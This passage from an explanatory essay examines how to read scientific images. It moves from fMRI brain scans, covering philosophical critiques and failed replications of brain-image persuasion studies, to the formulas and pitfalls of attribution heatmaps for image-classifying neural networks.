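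That is a guess about researchers' motives, but Kulvicki also offers an explanation of why detailed images are so appealing. People search an image much as they search the world around them, attending sometimes to an exact shade and sometimes only to which of two things is darker, so they feel closely in touch with what the image represents. This feeling is about how well they grasp the content and doesn't indicate whether the content is accurate.

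### Why a brain scan is not a photograph

The philosopher Adina Roskies (2007) attributes part of the appeal of brain scans to a mistaken comparison with photographs. In *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?*, she assumes that non-specialists think of brain scans as photographs of brain activity, and argues that the scans lack much of what makes photographs good evidence.

A photograph shares visible properties with its subject, such as shape and approximate colour, but brain activity has no visible properties for a scan to reproduce. The scanner applies a radio pulse and measures how quickly the magnetic signals from water molecules fall out of step. Neural activity affects the supply of oxygen in the blood, which in turn affects this rate. The response lags three to five seconds behind the activity, and the person has often finished the task by then.

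People also understand how photographs depend on their subjects. They know, for example, that the far side of a house could be a different colour without changing a photograph of the front. Few people know what could change in a brain without changing the scan. Neurons that excite other neurons and neurons that inhibit them both use energy, so both raise the signal. A large change in a few neurons may look the same as a small change in many, and a vein can carry the signal away from where the activity occurred. Roskies still considers fMRI a reliable guide to where blood flow has changed, within the limits of its resolution.

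The third difference is that brain scans are what Roskies calls belief-opaque, meaning that interpreting them requires information the image doesn't contain. Most of them show the signal during one task minus the signal during another. Suppose a region's signal is 105 while someone reads words and 100 while the same person looks at a cross. The difference is 5, and the region may appear as a bright patch. If the comparison task is looking at random letters instead, and the signal for that is 104, the difference is 1 and the patch may disappear, even though the reading data are the same. The picture doesn't show which comparison the researchers chose.

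Researchers also average many scans, sometimes from several people, whose scans they warp to a common brain shape. The resulting image looks just like one from a single person. Roskies compares it to a multiple-exposure photograph in which nobody can detect the separate exposures. The choice of statistical test can also change the image, but the image doesn't show which test the researchers used.

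### What a coloured region is evidence for

Klein (2010), in *Images are not the evidence in neuroimaging*, makes the stronger claim that these images are poor evidence for hypotheses about what a brain region does. Their colours show the results of significance tests. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, the null hypothesis is that the signal is the same in both tasks. The software colours the voxel if the data would be improbable under that hypothesis.

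Klein objects that the brain is causally dense, meaning that a change in one region affects activity almost everywhere else, if only slightly. The null hypothesis of no difference is therefore false nearly everywhere before anyone runs the experiment. A coloured voxel shows that the researchers had enough data to detect a difference, but the difference may have nothing to do with the voxel's function.

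The arithmetic of a simple test shows how much depends on the amount of data. Let d be the true difference in signal, s the standard deviation of one measurement of it, and n the number of independent measurements. The test statistic will be about

d√n / s

and researchers commonly count a value above 2 as significant. If d is only a tenth of s, the statistic is about 1 with 100 measurements and about 10 with 10,000. With enough scanning, colour would spread over most of a causally dense brain.

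Klein concludes that the images indicate where further analysis is worthwhile. This conclusion does not imply general scepticism about fMRI, because the further analysis rarely consists of simple significance tests. Klein's *Brain regions as difference-makers* proposes that some imaging experiments can show which regions make a systematic difference to a psychological process. Burock's *Over-Interpreting Functional Neuroimages* (2009) finds that experts tend to confuse knowing where a significant correlation lies with knowing how the brain works at that location.

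Machery (2012), in *Significance Testing in Neuroimagery*, replies that Klein misunderstands the null hypothesis. He argues that researchers test whether a difference is zero or close to zero. Because fMRI is noisy, it will rarely detect a trivial difference, so a coloured voxel probably marks a change large enough to reflect the region's involvement in the task.

In an online discussion of Machery's chapter, Klein accepted this point but asked how large a change has to be before it matters. Klein mentioned that single cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, can switch the surrounding tissue between very different patterns of firing. A small effect may therefore be important, and a large one may only be an after-effect of the real processing. Another participant pointed out that a region which only receives the result of a task would be active every time without contributing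 to it. Machery conceded that no formal procedure exists for deciding which effects are trivial. The defence assumes that functional changes are usually much larger than other changes, an empirical claim that Machery finds plausible.

Machery's reply is convincing for small, noisy studies, but it depends on their inability to detect trivial differences. With 10,000 measurements, the trivial difference in the example above would show up clearly. More data would therefore make each coloured voxel a less reliable sign of function unless researchers also set a minimum effect size.

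Others defend neuroimaging by what its analyses can rule out. *Severe tests in neuroimaging* applies the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of evidence, in which a hypothesis gains support by passing a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. *The Analysis of Data and the Evidential Scope of Neuroimaging Results* (2017) argues that different techniques reveal different patterns in the same data, and that researchers can get more robust results by combining them. Both defences fit Klein's view that the evidence lies in the analysis, not the picture.

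### Do brain images persuade readers?

Roskies did not test the assumption that lay people see brain scans as photographs. A year later, the psychologists McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that brain images make the text beside them more credible. They ran three experiments, which involved almost 400 college students in total according to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*. Students read short articles about brain research and rated how much sense the scientific reasoning made. Some articles described fictional studies and contained deliberate errors of reasoning. Ratings were higher with a brain image than with a bar graph, a topographical map of brain activation or no image. In one experiment, the students read a real news report. According to the magazine *The Psychologist*, they were more likely to agree with the report's conclusions when a picture of a brain accompanied it.

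McCabe and Castel thought that brain images persuade because they give an abstract mental process a physical basis. The finding became well known but did not hold up. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried and failed to build on it, so they ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 subjects, using materials similar to those in the news-report experiment. When they combined their results with the original data, the estimated effect was tiny, and its plausible range included zero.

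The psychologists Cayce Hook and Martha Farah gave people a description of a fictional study of obesity and self-control, with a bar chart, an fMRI scan or a photograph of cookies. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports that the scans made the descriptions more interesting but did not change how people judged the reasoning. *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* describes four experiments in which 1,476 people eligible for jury service read summaries of criminal cases. Brain images had no detectable effect on their verdicts, sentences or judgements of blame beyond that of an expert's verbal testimony about the brain.

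BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013) suggests that the picture may have added little because the neuroscience in the news report had already persuaded readers. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* describes an experiment in which Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological phenomena, with or without irrelevant statements about the brain. The statements made the bad explanations more satisfying, and Michael and colleagues replicated this result. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found a mild overall effect of neuroscience information, but that estimate covers text as well as images.

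The way readers encounter an image may also matter. Schweitzer and colleagues (2013) found that brain images raised ratings only when readers had first seen a version without an image. Scientific American's *The seductive allure of neuroscience and the science of persuasion* argues that the effect probably depends on whether the image is central to the message and whether readers are willing and able to think the message through. Keehner and colleagues compared several kinds of brain image and found that some, such as pictures of the whole brain, were more convincing than others. But *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* notes that the study had no control group without an image, so it can't show that any of the images added credibility.

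The failed replications are strong evidence against the claim that a brain scan makes a weak article much more convincing. They are weaker evidence about whether readers understand scans. Someone could take a scan for a photograph, believe that the patch shows the exact outline of the active tissue, and still rate the article the same as a reader who saw a bar chart. In a commentary carried by the radio station KNKX (2013), the writer suggests that perhaps even non-experts know that scans are not direct views of the mind. That would explain the null results, but the experiments measured agreement and ratings of reasoning, not what readers thought the colours meant. They therefore didn't test Roskies's assumption about lay readers, though the argument that scans differ from photographs doesn't depend on that assumption.

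### Which features of a machine-made image represent

Scientists need to know which visible features of an image to read before they ask how much of its detail to trust. Building on Goodman's account, Perini holds in *Visual Representation* that readers must know an image's conventions even when reading it feels automatic. For example, a grey tone in a watercolour calls for a different interpretation from one in a black-and-white photograph.

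Perini's main example of a machine-made image is the electron micrograph. A technician stains a thin biological sample with a material that deflects electrons and doesn't mix with the tissue. Electrons pass through the tissue and produce light areas in the image. By convention, scientists read the shape of the light areas as the shape of the tissue, and the causal process gives them a reason to believe this reading. A drawing with the same shapes would represent the same structure, but it wouldn't have the same standing as evidence.

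If the stain is faulty, a micrograph may represent a structure that the sample doesn't have. Scientists therefore need some assurance that the procedure is reliable, either from understanding how it works or from experience with its results. Once they have that assurance, they can interpret shapes that nobody has seen before, which is how micrographs lead to discoveries.

Perini also discusses pairs of images, studied by the sociologist Michael Lynch, that place a schematic drawing next to a micrograph of the same kind of cell. The drawing leaves out detail, as Kulvicki's coarser brain image would, but it also makes a general claim about cells of that kind, whereas the micrograph shows one sample. A less detailed picture can therefore claim more than a detailed one, and the extra claim needs evidence from more than one sample.

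Meynell (2013), in *Parsing pictures*, criticises Perini's reliance on Goodman. People stipulate which marks have meaning in a chemical diagram, but they have to discover which ones do in a micrograph of something new, and they will drop a convention that turns out not to fit the facts. Meynell adds that pigeons and macaques can recognise things in pictures, though it makes little sense to say they follow conventions. Meynell instead recommends the work of John Willats, who analyses how a picture projects a scene onto a surface and what its dots, lines and regions stand for. On this approach the micrograph is an orthogonal projection, which preserves relative sizes and shapes parallel to the picture's surface but gives little indication of depth. Meynell allows that Perini's method may still suit graphs and diagrams.

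Downes (2012), in *How Much Work Do Scientific Images Do?*, doubts that any one theory covers all scientific images. Perini defines visual representations by their spatial relations, but Downes cites a study whose result was the colour of lice that live on cockatoos. The researchers photographed the lice under identical lighting to compare how dark they were. Perini does allow colour to contribute to meaning, so the example calls for a change of emphasis more than a new theory. Downes's more serious objection concerns fMRI images, which look like pictures of a brain. So much processing separates them from the brain that Downes thinks many of them work more like graphs, as displays of data.

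Heatmaps combine the two cases that Meynell separates. In an activation map, a programmer stipulates that red means a strong response from a unit in the network, as someone might choose the colours of a graph. But researchers have to find out what the unit responds to by showing the network many inputs, and their first interpretation may be wrong.

### From brains to networks

Kulvicki's floor also applies to heatmaps. The enlarged 7 × 7 grid described earlier still has a floor of 49 numbers, however smooth it looks. If a researcher claims only that the network responded more to the left half of the photograph than to the right, a map with two colours would be enough. But it would look cartoonish and hide any exceptions within each half, so it is safer to print it beside the full map than in place of it.

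Heatmaps are belief-opaque too, as the similar husky and flute maps showed. A caption can state the class, the layer and any reference image used for comparison, but it can't make readers as familiar with how heatmaps are made as they are with cameras.

Roskies's points about measurement mostly don't carry over to neural networks. A scanner infers neural activity from its effects on blood, whereas a program can read a network's activations directly and compute its gradients from the weights. A fixed network usually gives the same numbers each time it processes the same image, so researchers don't need to average dozens of runs to find a signal. The remaining uncertainty is about how those numbers relate to the network's answer.

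Klein's argument applies only partly to heatmaps, because most don't report significance tests. But deep networks can also be causally dense. If nearly every pixel has some effect on the score, a value above zero is hardly informative, and the reader needs to know how large an effect matters. Researchers can investigate this in a network by covering a region or switching off a unit, running the network again and measuring the change in the score, and they can repeat the test on thousands of images. Neuroscientists can rarely switch off part of a volunteer's brain and replay the same moment. Klein's advice to treat images as a guide to further analysis is thus easier to follow for networks. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* similarly recommends using saliency maps to generate hypotheses.

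The persuasion experiments are the weakest basis for conclusions about heatmaps, because their participants could judge an article from its text without relying on the picture. A doctor who has only a model's diagnosis and a heatmap has much less other information, so the heatmap may influence the doctor more than the picture influenced those participants.

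## What the value at one pixel means in an attribution map

Two attribution maps of the same photograph can have very different values at the same pixel and both be correct, because their formulas measure different things. The plain gradient is the rate at which a class score changes as the pixel changes. Most other methods either modify the gradient or change the image and run the network again.

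### Four other formulas

As before, S is the score of the chosen class and xᵢ the value of pixel i. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value:

xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

In a linear model with no added constant, the product of a pixel's gradient and its value is exactly what the pixel contributes to the score. In the earlier three-pixel model, the products are 0, −20 and 0. In a deep network, the product is what the pixel would contribute if the gradient stayed the same as the pixel's value dropped to zero. A difference between neighbouring pixels in the map can come from the network or from the photograph. If two neighbours both have a gradient of 2 but their brightness is 10 and 200, the map shows 20 and 400. *SmoothGrad* points out that a black and white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradients have none.

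Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline image x⁰, often a black one:

(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program blends the baseline into the photograph in a few dozen steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the results and multiplies by the pixel's distance from the baseline. The values of all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(x⁰) because their sum is a line integral of the gradient, which equals the difference between the scores at the two ends (Bau, 2024, *Salience Maps*). Each pixel's value is therefore its share of that difference. Neighbouring pixels can have different values because the network was more sensitive to one of them along the path, or because one is further from the baseline.

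SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times and averages the gradients:

(1/n) × Σ ∂S(x + noise)/∂xᵢ

The paper recommends noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. The value at one pixel is the average rate at which the model's output changes with that pixel, across images similar to the original. It therefore measures the output's sensitivity to the pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to the output. A difference between neighbouring pixels reflects a difference in average sensitivity, plus some sampling error. With 50 copies, the error in each average is about a seventh of the spread among the individual gradients.

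Occlusion uses no gradients. A program covers part of the image with a plain patch, runs the network again and records how much the score falls:

S(x) − S(x with the patch at position i)

Bau describes the original version of occlusion, in which Zeiler and Fergus slid a small grey square across the whole image. Covering a Pomeranian's face sharply reduced the score for "Pomeranian", while covering most other places had little effect. Each value measures the effect of covering a whole patch, not just the pixel at its centre. Two patches 20 pixels wide and one pixel apart share 95% of their area, so neighbouring values are usually close whatever the network computes. The small difference between them depends on two thin strips, one newly covered and one newly exposed. Bau notes that the choice of mask is arbitrary, since a circle or a blur would work as well as a grey square.

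These formulas can give different values for the same pixel. Suppose the score depends on only one pixel, whose brightness is 200. The score rises by one point for each unit of brightness up to 100, then stays at 100.

| Method | Value at the pixel | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | A tiny change in the pixel would not change the score |
| Gradient times input | 0 | At the present slope, the pixel contributes nothing |
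| SmoothGrad, noise of 50 units | about 0.02 | The slope is zero in nearly all the noisy copies |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 100 | The pixel accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 100 |
| Occlusion with mid-grey (128) | 0 | The score is the same with a mid-grey pixel |
| Occlusion with black | 100 | The score falls to 0 with a black pixel |

All six values are correct. Which one to use in judging whether the pixel matters depends on what change the reader has in mind.

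Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey such methods and argue that none is free of assumptions. They trace the differences between methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference to compare with, the path from the reference to the input, how to perturb the input, and the rule for passing credit back through the network. They also report an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. As the table illustrates, this disagreement doesn't show that any of the methods made an error. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes these methods as estimating either local sensitivity at a given input or a contribution relative to a baseline or set of perturbations that the analyst chose.

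### Why gradient maps look grainy

Raw gradient maps are full of speckle, with bright and dark pixels side by side in no obvious pattern. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three explanations from earlier work. The network may really depend on scattered pixels. The gradient may change abruptly because a ReLU network computes a function made of many flat pieces joined at sharp creases. Or important features may have small gradients because the score no longer changes with them, as in the example above. This last explanation accounts for faint objects better than for speckle.

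*SmoothGrad* tracked the gradient at a single pixel while moving in tiny steps from one photograph to a slightly noisy copy. The gradient swung widely, even though people could not tell the two ends apart and the network classified every image along the way correctly. The paper concluded that much of the grain in a saliency map may be essentially meaningless local variation. A related effect, called shattered gradients, occurs in deep networks without shortcuts between layers, where the gradients at nearby inputs become almost unrelated, like white noise.

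Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, defend the opposite view, that the grain reflects the network's real reliance on fine detail. They trained otherwise identical networks with either ReLU or a version of it with the crease rounded off. For small networks trained on photographs, the average spatial frequency of the gradient maps, which is higher for grainier maps, was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with the rounded version, on a scale that is only meaningful for comparison. Depth made little difference, which doesn't fit easily with an explanation based on shattering. However, they measured the grain within a map, not how gradients change from one input to the next.

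The experiment shows that the grain comes from the network and not from an error in computing the gradient. But someone who calls it meaningless can accept that, since *SmoothGrad* also blames ReLU. The two sides differ mainly about the size of change that matters. Take a score that depends on one input:

S(x) = sin x + 0.01 sin 1000x

The second term is a ripple that never moves the score by more than 0.01. The gradient is cos x + 10 cos 1000x, so the ripple's amplitude is now ten times that of the main term. Taking a gradient multiplies each ripple's amplitude by its frequency. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) attributes the noisy look of gradient maps to this kind of bias. Here the gradient correctly predicts the effect of changing x by a ten-thousandth, but is almost useless for predicting the effect of changing it by a tenth.

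SmoothGrad suppresses the ripple by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Apart from sampling error, the result is the gradient of the averaged score, so the map is accurate for a blurred version of the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues call such a version a surrogate and use the change in average frequency to estimate how far its map departs from the original. SmoothGrad lowered the frequency from 0.390 to 0.286 in the ReLU network but only from 0.202 to 0.196 in the rounded one, which had less ripple to remove.

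A SmoothGrad map is therefore better for studying changes large enough for people to see, while the raw map is better for studying adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people don't notice but the network changes its answer. *SmoothGrad* notes that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest and that earlier researchers used this to make adversarial examples. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), networks trained to resist such examples had sparser maps that changed less when the researchers added noise to the input. However, the maps could become less stable relative to the network's output, and smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training largely fixed this.

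Each speck in a raw gradient map carries meaning, since it shows the gradient at that pixel. But a dark pixel between two bright ones doesn't mean that the network ignores that pixel. Bau finds that implausible because all three pixels probably belong to one shape that the network detected.

### Adding the same function to every class score

A gradient can also be correct about a score that has no bearing on the network's answer. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this with a short argument. Let fᵢ(x) be the score for class i, and add the same function g(x) to all the scores. The probability of class i becomes

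e^(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = (e^g × e^fᵢ) / (e^g × Σⱼ e^fⱼ) = e^fᵢ / Σⱼ e^fⱼ

which is what it was before. But the gradient of each score is now ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be any function with a gradient.

In the earlier softmax example, the scores 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 gave probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. Suppose 100t is added to every score, where t is the brightness of the top left pixel, from 0 to 1. If t is 0.5, the scores become 53.2, 55.1 and 48.3. The probabilities do not change for any t, but the gradient at that pixel rises by 100 in the map for every class, so the corner may well be the brightest point in all three maps.

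*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect on a standard image network with Grad-CAM, the coarser method from Birchfield's experiment. The original heatmaps were meant to locate a soccer ball. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the raw scores kept highlighting the upper left corner, while those from the probabilities did not change.

The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't penalise a network for having a large g, even if nobody adds one deliberately. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why gradient maps of ordinary networks look sensible. They suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images of each class look like. If e^fᵢ is proportional to the joint probability of the image and class i, then the gradient of fᵢ shows how to change the image to make it more typical of that class. This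 is different from showing what made the network score one class above another.

To test the idea, they trained four versions of a network on small photographs in 100 classes. They brought the implicit image model closer to real images in one version and pushed it further away in another. The first had clearer gradient maps, and the second had the noisiest of the four. They then used each version's maps to choose pixels whose removal should have little effect on the ordinary version. The first version's maps worked better for this than the ordinary network's own maps. That supports their hypothesis, and it also shows that a map can do well on such a test without describing the network it came from. A third version, trained only to keep its gradients small, did about as well, so the improvement doesn't require explicit training on the image model.

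Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using the gradients of raw scores to interpret a classifier. Computing gradients from the probability or the loss removes g, but they point out that these gradients are close to zero when the network is very confident, so slight noise can dominate them. Another way to remove g is to subtract one class score from another before taking the gradient:

(f_A + g) − (f_B + g) = f_A − f_B

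This difference is the logarithm of the odds of A against B. Its gradient depends only on the probabilities, but readers have to interpret the map as a comparison between the two classes.

### Black pixels and black baselines

With a black baseline and black encoded as 0, integrated gradients always gives a black pixel the value

(0 − 0) × (average gradient) = 0

This holds no matter how strongly the network depends on that pixel. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee pointed out this problem in the journal *Distill* in 2020. Gradient times input has the same problem. *SmoothGrad* gives the example of a black ball on a white background, where the map can never highlight the ball even if the network correctly recognises it.

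Suppose the score for "ball" depends on one pixel of the ball and equals 100 × (1 − x), where x runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. In the photograph the pixel is black, so the score is 100 and the gradient is −100. Integrated gradients gives this pixel the following values:

| Baseline | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | (0 − 0) × −100 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | (0 − 0.5) × −100 | 50 |
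| White (1) | (0 − 1) × −100 | 100 |

The zero correctly measures how much of the difference from an all-black image this pixel explains, but that is an odd thing to measure. The value would be zero however sensitive the network was to the pixel. A dark area of the map over a black object therefore fails the causal condition for a content-bearing feature, because it doesn't depend on the network. Nearly black pixels have much the same problem, since the formula multiplies their gradients by a number close to zero.

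A grey baseline guarantees a value of zero for grey pixels instead. Occlusion has the same problem, because covering part of a grey wall with a grey square changes almost nothing. Averaging over many baselines, such as a sample of training photographs, removes the guaranteed zero, but each value then compares the pixel with a typical one, which depends on the sample. *Saliency Maps* warns that the choice of baseline greatly affects the explanation, and that readers should always interpret such maps relative to it.

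### When the encoding changes the map

A blind spot at zero is more troublesome because zero need not mean black. Some programs encode brightness from 0 to 1, others from −1 to 0 or around an average. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested how much this matters. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with brightness from −1 to 0, using the same weights and adjusting only the constants in the first layer. If the first network computes w·x + b, the second receives x + m and computes

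w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

so everything after that step is identical, including the answers.

A single unit with weight 2, constant 1 and input 0.8 outputs 2 × 0.8 + 1 = 2.6. If the input is shifted by −1 to −0.2 and the constant is raised to 3 to compensate, the output is still 2.6. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input changes from 1.6 to −0.4. On a map that shows positive values in red and negative values in blue, the mark would change from red to blue.

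Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in their maps. Raw gradients were identical for the two networks, while gradient times input differed. Integrated gradients differed when the baseline was an image of zeros, but not when it was an image filled with the darkest value in the data, because that baseline shifts with the encoding. SmoothGrad was as stable or unstable as the method they applied it to. They then added a checkerboard image to every input instead of a uniform shift, and again cancelled it in the first layer. The checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every baseline they tried, although it had no effect on the networks' answers.

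The checkerboard result is less damaging than it looks. If the analyst had also added the checkerboard to the baseline, the differences xᵢ − xᵢ⁰ would have stayed the same, and so would the map. The map changed because the analyst kept the old baseline after changing what its numbers stood for. But a reader can't tell from a finished heatmap whether someone made that mistake.

### A pixel that only cancels a nuisance

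The suppressor variables described earlier are inputs that a model needs even though they have no statistical link with the target. The following version makes it clear what their values mean. Let s be the target and d a nuisance that is independent of it, such as the lighting. The model receives

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

and has to recover s. With weights w₁ and w₂, its output is w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)d. For this to equal s whatever d is, w₁ must be 1 and w₂ must be −1.

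In this example, the model outputs the target s by computing x₁ − x₂, where x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, and d is independent of s. The gradient map is (1, −1), so without signs the two inputs look equally important. Gradient times input is even less helpful, because its values change with d even when the target stays the same. If s is 1, they are 6 and −5 when d is 5, and 10 and −9 when d is 9. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same values as gradient times input, and SmoothGrad gives the same values as the gradient. Replacing x₂ with zero when d is 5 changes the output from 1 to 6. All these methods mark x₂ as important, but knowing x₂ alone would not help anyone guess s. Agreement between methods is therefore no evidence that the highlighted part carries information about the target.

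The −1 correctly describes the effect of raising x₂ while x₁ stays fixed. This rarely happens in the data, because a change in d moves both inputs together and the two effects cancel. In a signed map, a red pixel next to an equally strong blue one may mean that the network measures the difference between them.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether informative features, suppressors or something else gets the highest values in practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information but could act as a suppressor where it covered the animal. In the third, the training images had no watermark. They compared the average importance inside the watermarked area with the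 average over the whole image, using the same test photographs with and without the watermark.

For all five attribution methods and in every setting, the ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network had learned the watermark as a clue or as irrelevant explained only 2% or 3%. Yet the networks had learned different things, since those that had used the watermark as a clue scored 0.92 on a standard measure of accuracy when the clue still worked and 0.79 when it no longer did.

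Clark and colleagues then inverted the encoding, so that higher numbers meant darker pixels, and retrained the networks. Accuracy was about the same, but two of the five methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it in all three settings, and integrated gradients did so in two of the three settings. This is unsurprising given the formulas, because inverting the encoding changes a bright watermark's pixel values from large to small. Integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from a baseline, and Sarpong and Commey note that one of the other two methods is equivalent to gradient times input in some networks.

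The paper concludes that such maps mostly reflect the brightness and contrast of the test image and are largely independent of the model. The comparison between useful and useless watermarks is strong evidence that a bright watermark in a map can't show which kind the network has learned. The case for complete independence is weaker, because networks that had never seen a watermark did somewhat worse on images that had one. Part of the importance they gave it may therefore have been a real response to something unfamiliar. The paper also discards the signs of the attribution values, so its maps can't distinguish a network that adds the watermark to its evidence from one that subtracts it.

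### What the impossibility theorem says

The problems so far concern particular formulas. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result about every method with two properties:

- A method is complete if its values add up to the score for the image minus the average score for the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is just a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function.

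Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP is a method from game theory that averages the effect of adding a feature to every possible combination of the others.

A user may want to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves when one feature changes by up to δ from its current value, such as whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases. The theorem requires two conditions. First, the feature's range must extend beyond that interval, and the baseline must have some chance of falling outside it. Second, the model class must include models that combine any behaviour under test inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition when the behaviour under test is piecewise linear.

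Then, for any rule that decides from the attribution alone,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Here specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly switching to the second, each for the model for which that chance is lowest. Tossing a coin without looking at the map gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

A model with one feature shows why. Let the feature be 10 and the baseline 0, and consider two models that are linear between these points:

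| Feature value | 0 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model A | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Score in model B | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Completeness requires a value of 5 − 0 = 5 in both models, but near 10, raising the feature increases the score in A and lowers it in B. The proof extends this to many features by changing how the model behaves far from the image, which can give the attribution any desired value. So raising a pixel with a positive attribution may not raise the score, and raising one with zero attribution may still change it.

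The theorem concerns the worst case, so such models might be rare in practice. In response, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the gradient between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tried to predict from attributions how each network would respond to changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a method called LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did clearly better than guessing on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, so they don't show that larger regions are equally unpredictable.

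The theorem leaves several things possible. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Most attribution methods are correct for linear models. Someone who knows more about the model than the attribution can combine the two. And a user can always change the feature and run the network again. If the score never changes faster than some limit L, testing n random values in the interval will detect a change in score of at least ε with probability

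1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never report a change where there is none. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tests of one pixel give a probability of 92%. The cost grows steeply for combinations of pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs to check ten pixels together with more than 90% sensitivity.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, so Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) are mistaken when they describe this theorem, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Their own theorem concerns rankings of features. If two features are strongly correlated, retraining the same kind of model can reverse which of them is more important. A single ranking that puts one above the other will then be wrong for some of the models. So no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and order every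 pair. They checked the proof by computer, and they propose averaging over many trained models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate.

Their theorem is about a feature's overall importance in a model, and most of their examples are tables of data. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are also strongly correlated, so it is reasonable to expect something similar in heatmaps. One pixel may be slightly brighter than the next in this network's heatmap but not in that of another network trained the same way. The difference would therefore be a poor basis for a claim about huskies, or about networks that recognise them.

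### Why this class, and why not that one

A reader who knows the formula and the baseline may still not know the map's frame of reference. *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, by Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, classifies explanations by frame of reference and granularity. The frame of reference is either pointwise ("why husky?") or contrastive ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). Granularity is either fine, for a single class such as husky, or coarse, for a group such as dogs.

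An invented classifier shows how much the answers can differ. Let M measure how dog-like the muzzle is and E how pale the eyes are, and suppose the scores are

husky = 5M + 2E, shih-tzu = 5M − 2E, Persian cat = −3M

Take the score for "dog" to be the average of the two dog scores, which is 5M.

| Question | Weight of the muzzle | Weight of the eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | 5 | 2 |
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | 0 | 4 |
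| Why dog? | 5 | 0 |
| Why dog and not Persian cat? | 8 | 0 |

The muzzle is the brightest region in three of the maps and blank in the other. It is blank there because it doesn't favour a husky over a shih-tzu, though the network may still have detected it. Someone who used the map for "why husky?" to answer "why not shih-tzu?" would pick the muzzle, the one part of the face that makes no difference to the choice between the two breeds.

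The contrastive weights are differences between two class scores, so they also have the advantage that, unlike the pointwise map for "husky", they don't change when g(x) is added to every score.

Elisha and colleagues argue that most tests of heatmaps measure only pointwise accuracy, and they propose four new measures. In the measure for contrasts between two classes, they black out the most important 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and track the difference between the two classes' probabilities. If the map highlights the pixels that separate the classes, covering them should shift the probabilities towards the rival class. Blacking out can't change pixels that are already black, but they report the same trends with blurring and other kinds of masking.

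Their taxonomy leaves out the baseline, which is part of the reference frame. It counts integrated gradients as pointwise because the method explains a single class, but each value also depends on a comparison with a baseline image. "Why husky, compared with a black image?" is also a different question from "why husky, compared with a blurred copy?" A caption for an integrated gradients map needs to name the baseline as well as the class and any rival class.

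## What a bright region means in activation, Grad-CAM and attention maps

A program usually computes activation maps, Grad-CAM maps and attention maps at one of the network's layers, then stretches them over the photograph. A value in a deep layer can depend on pixels far from the ones it covers, even though the stretching makes it seem to belong to those pixels.

### How much of the image one activation depends on

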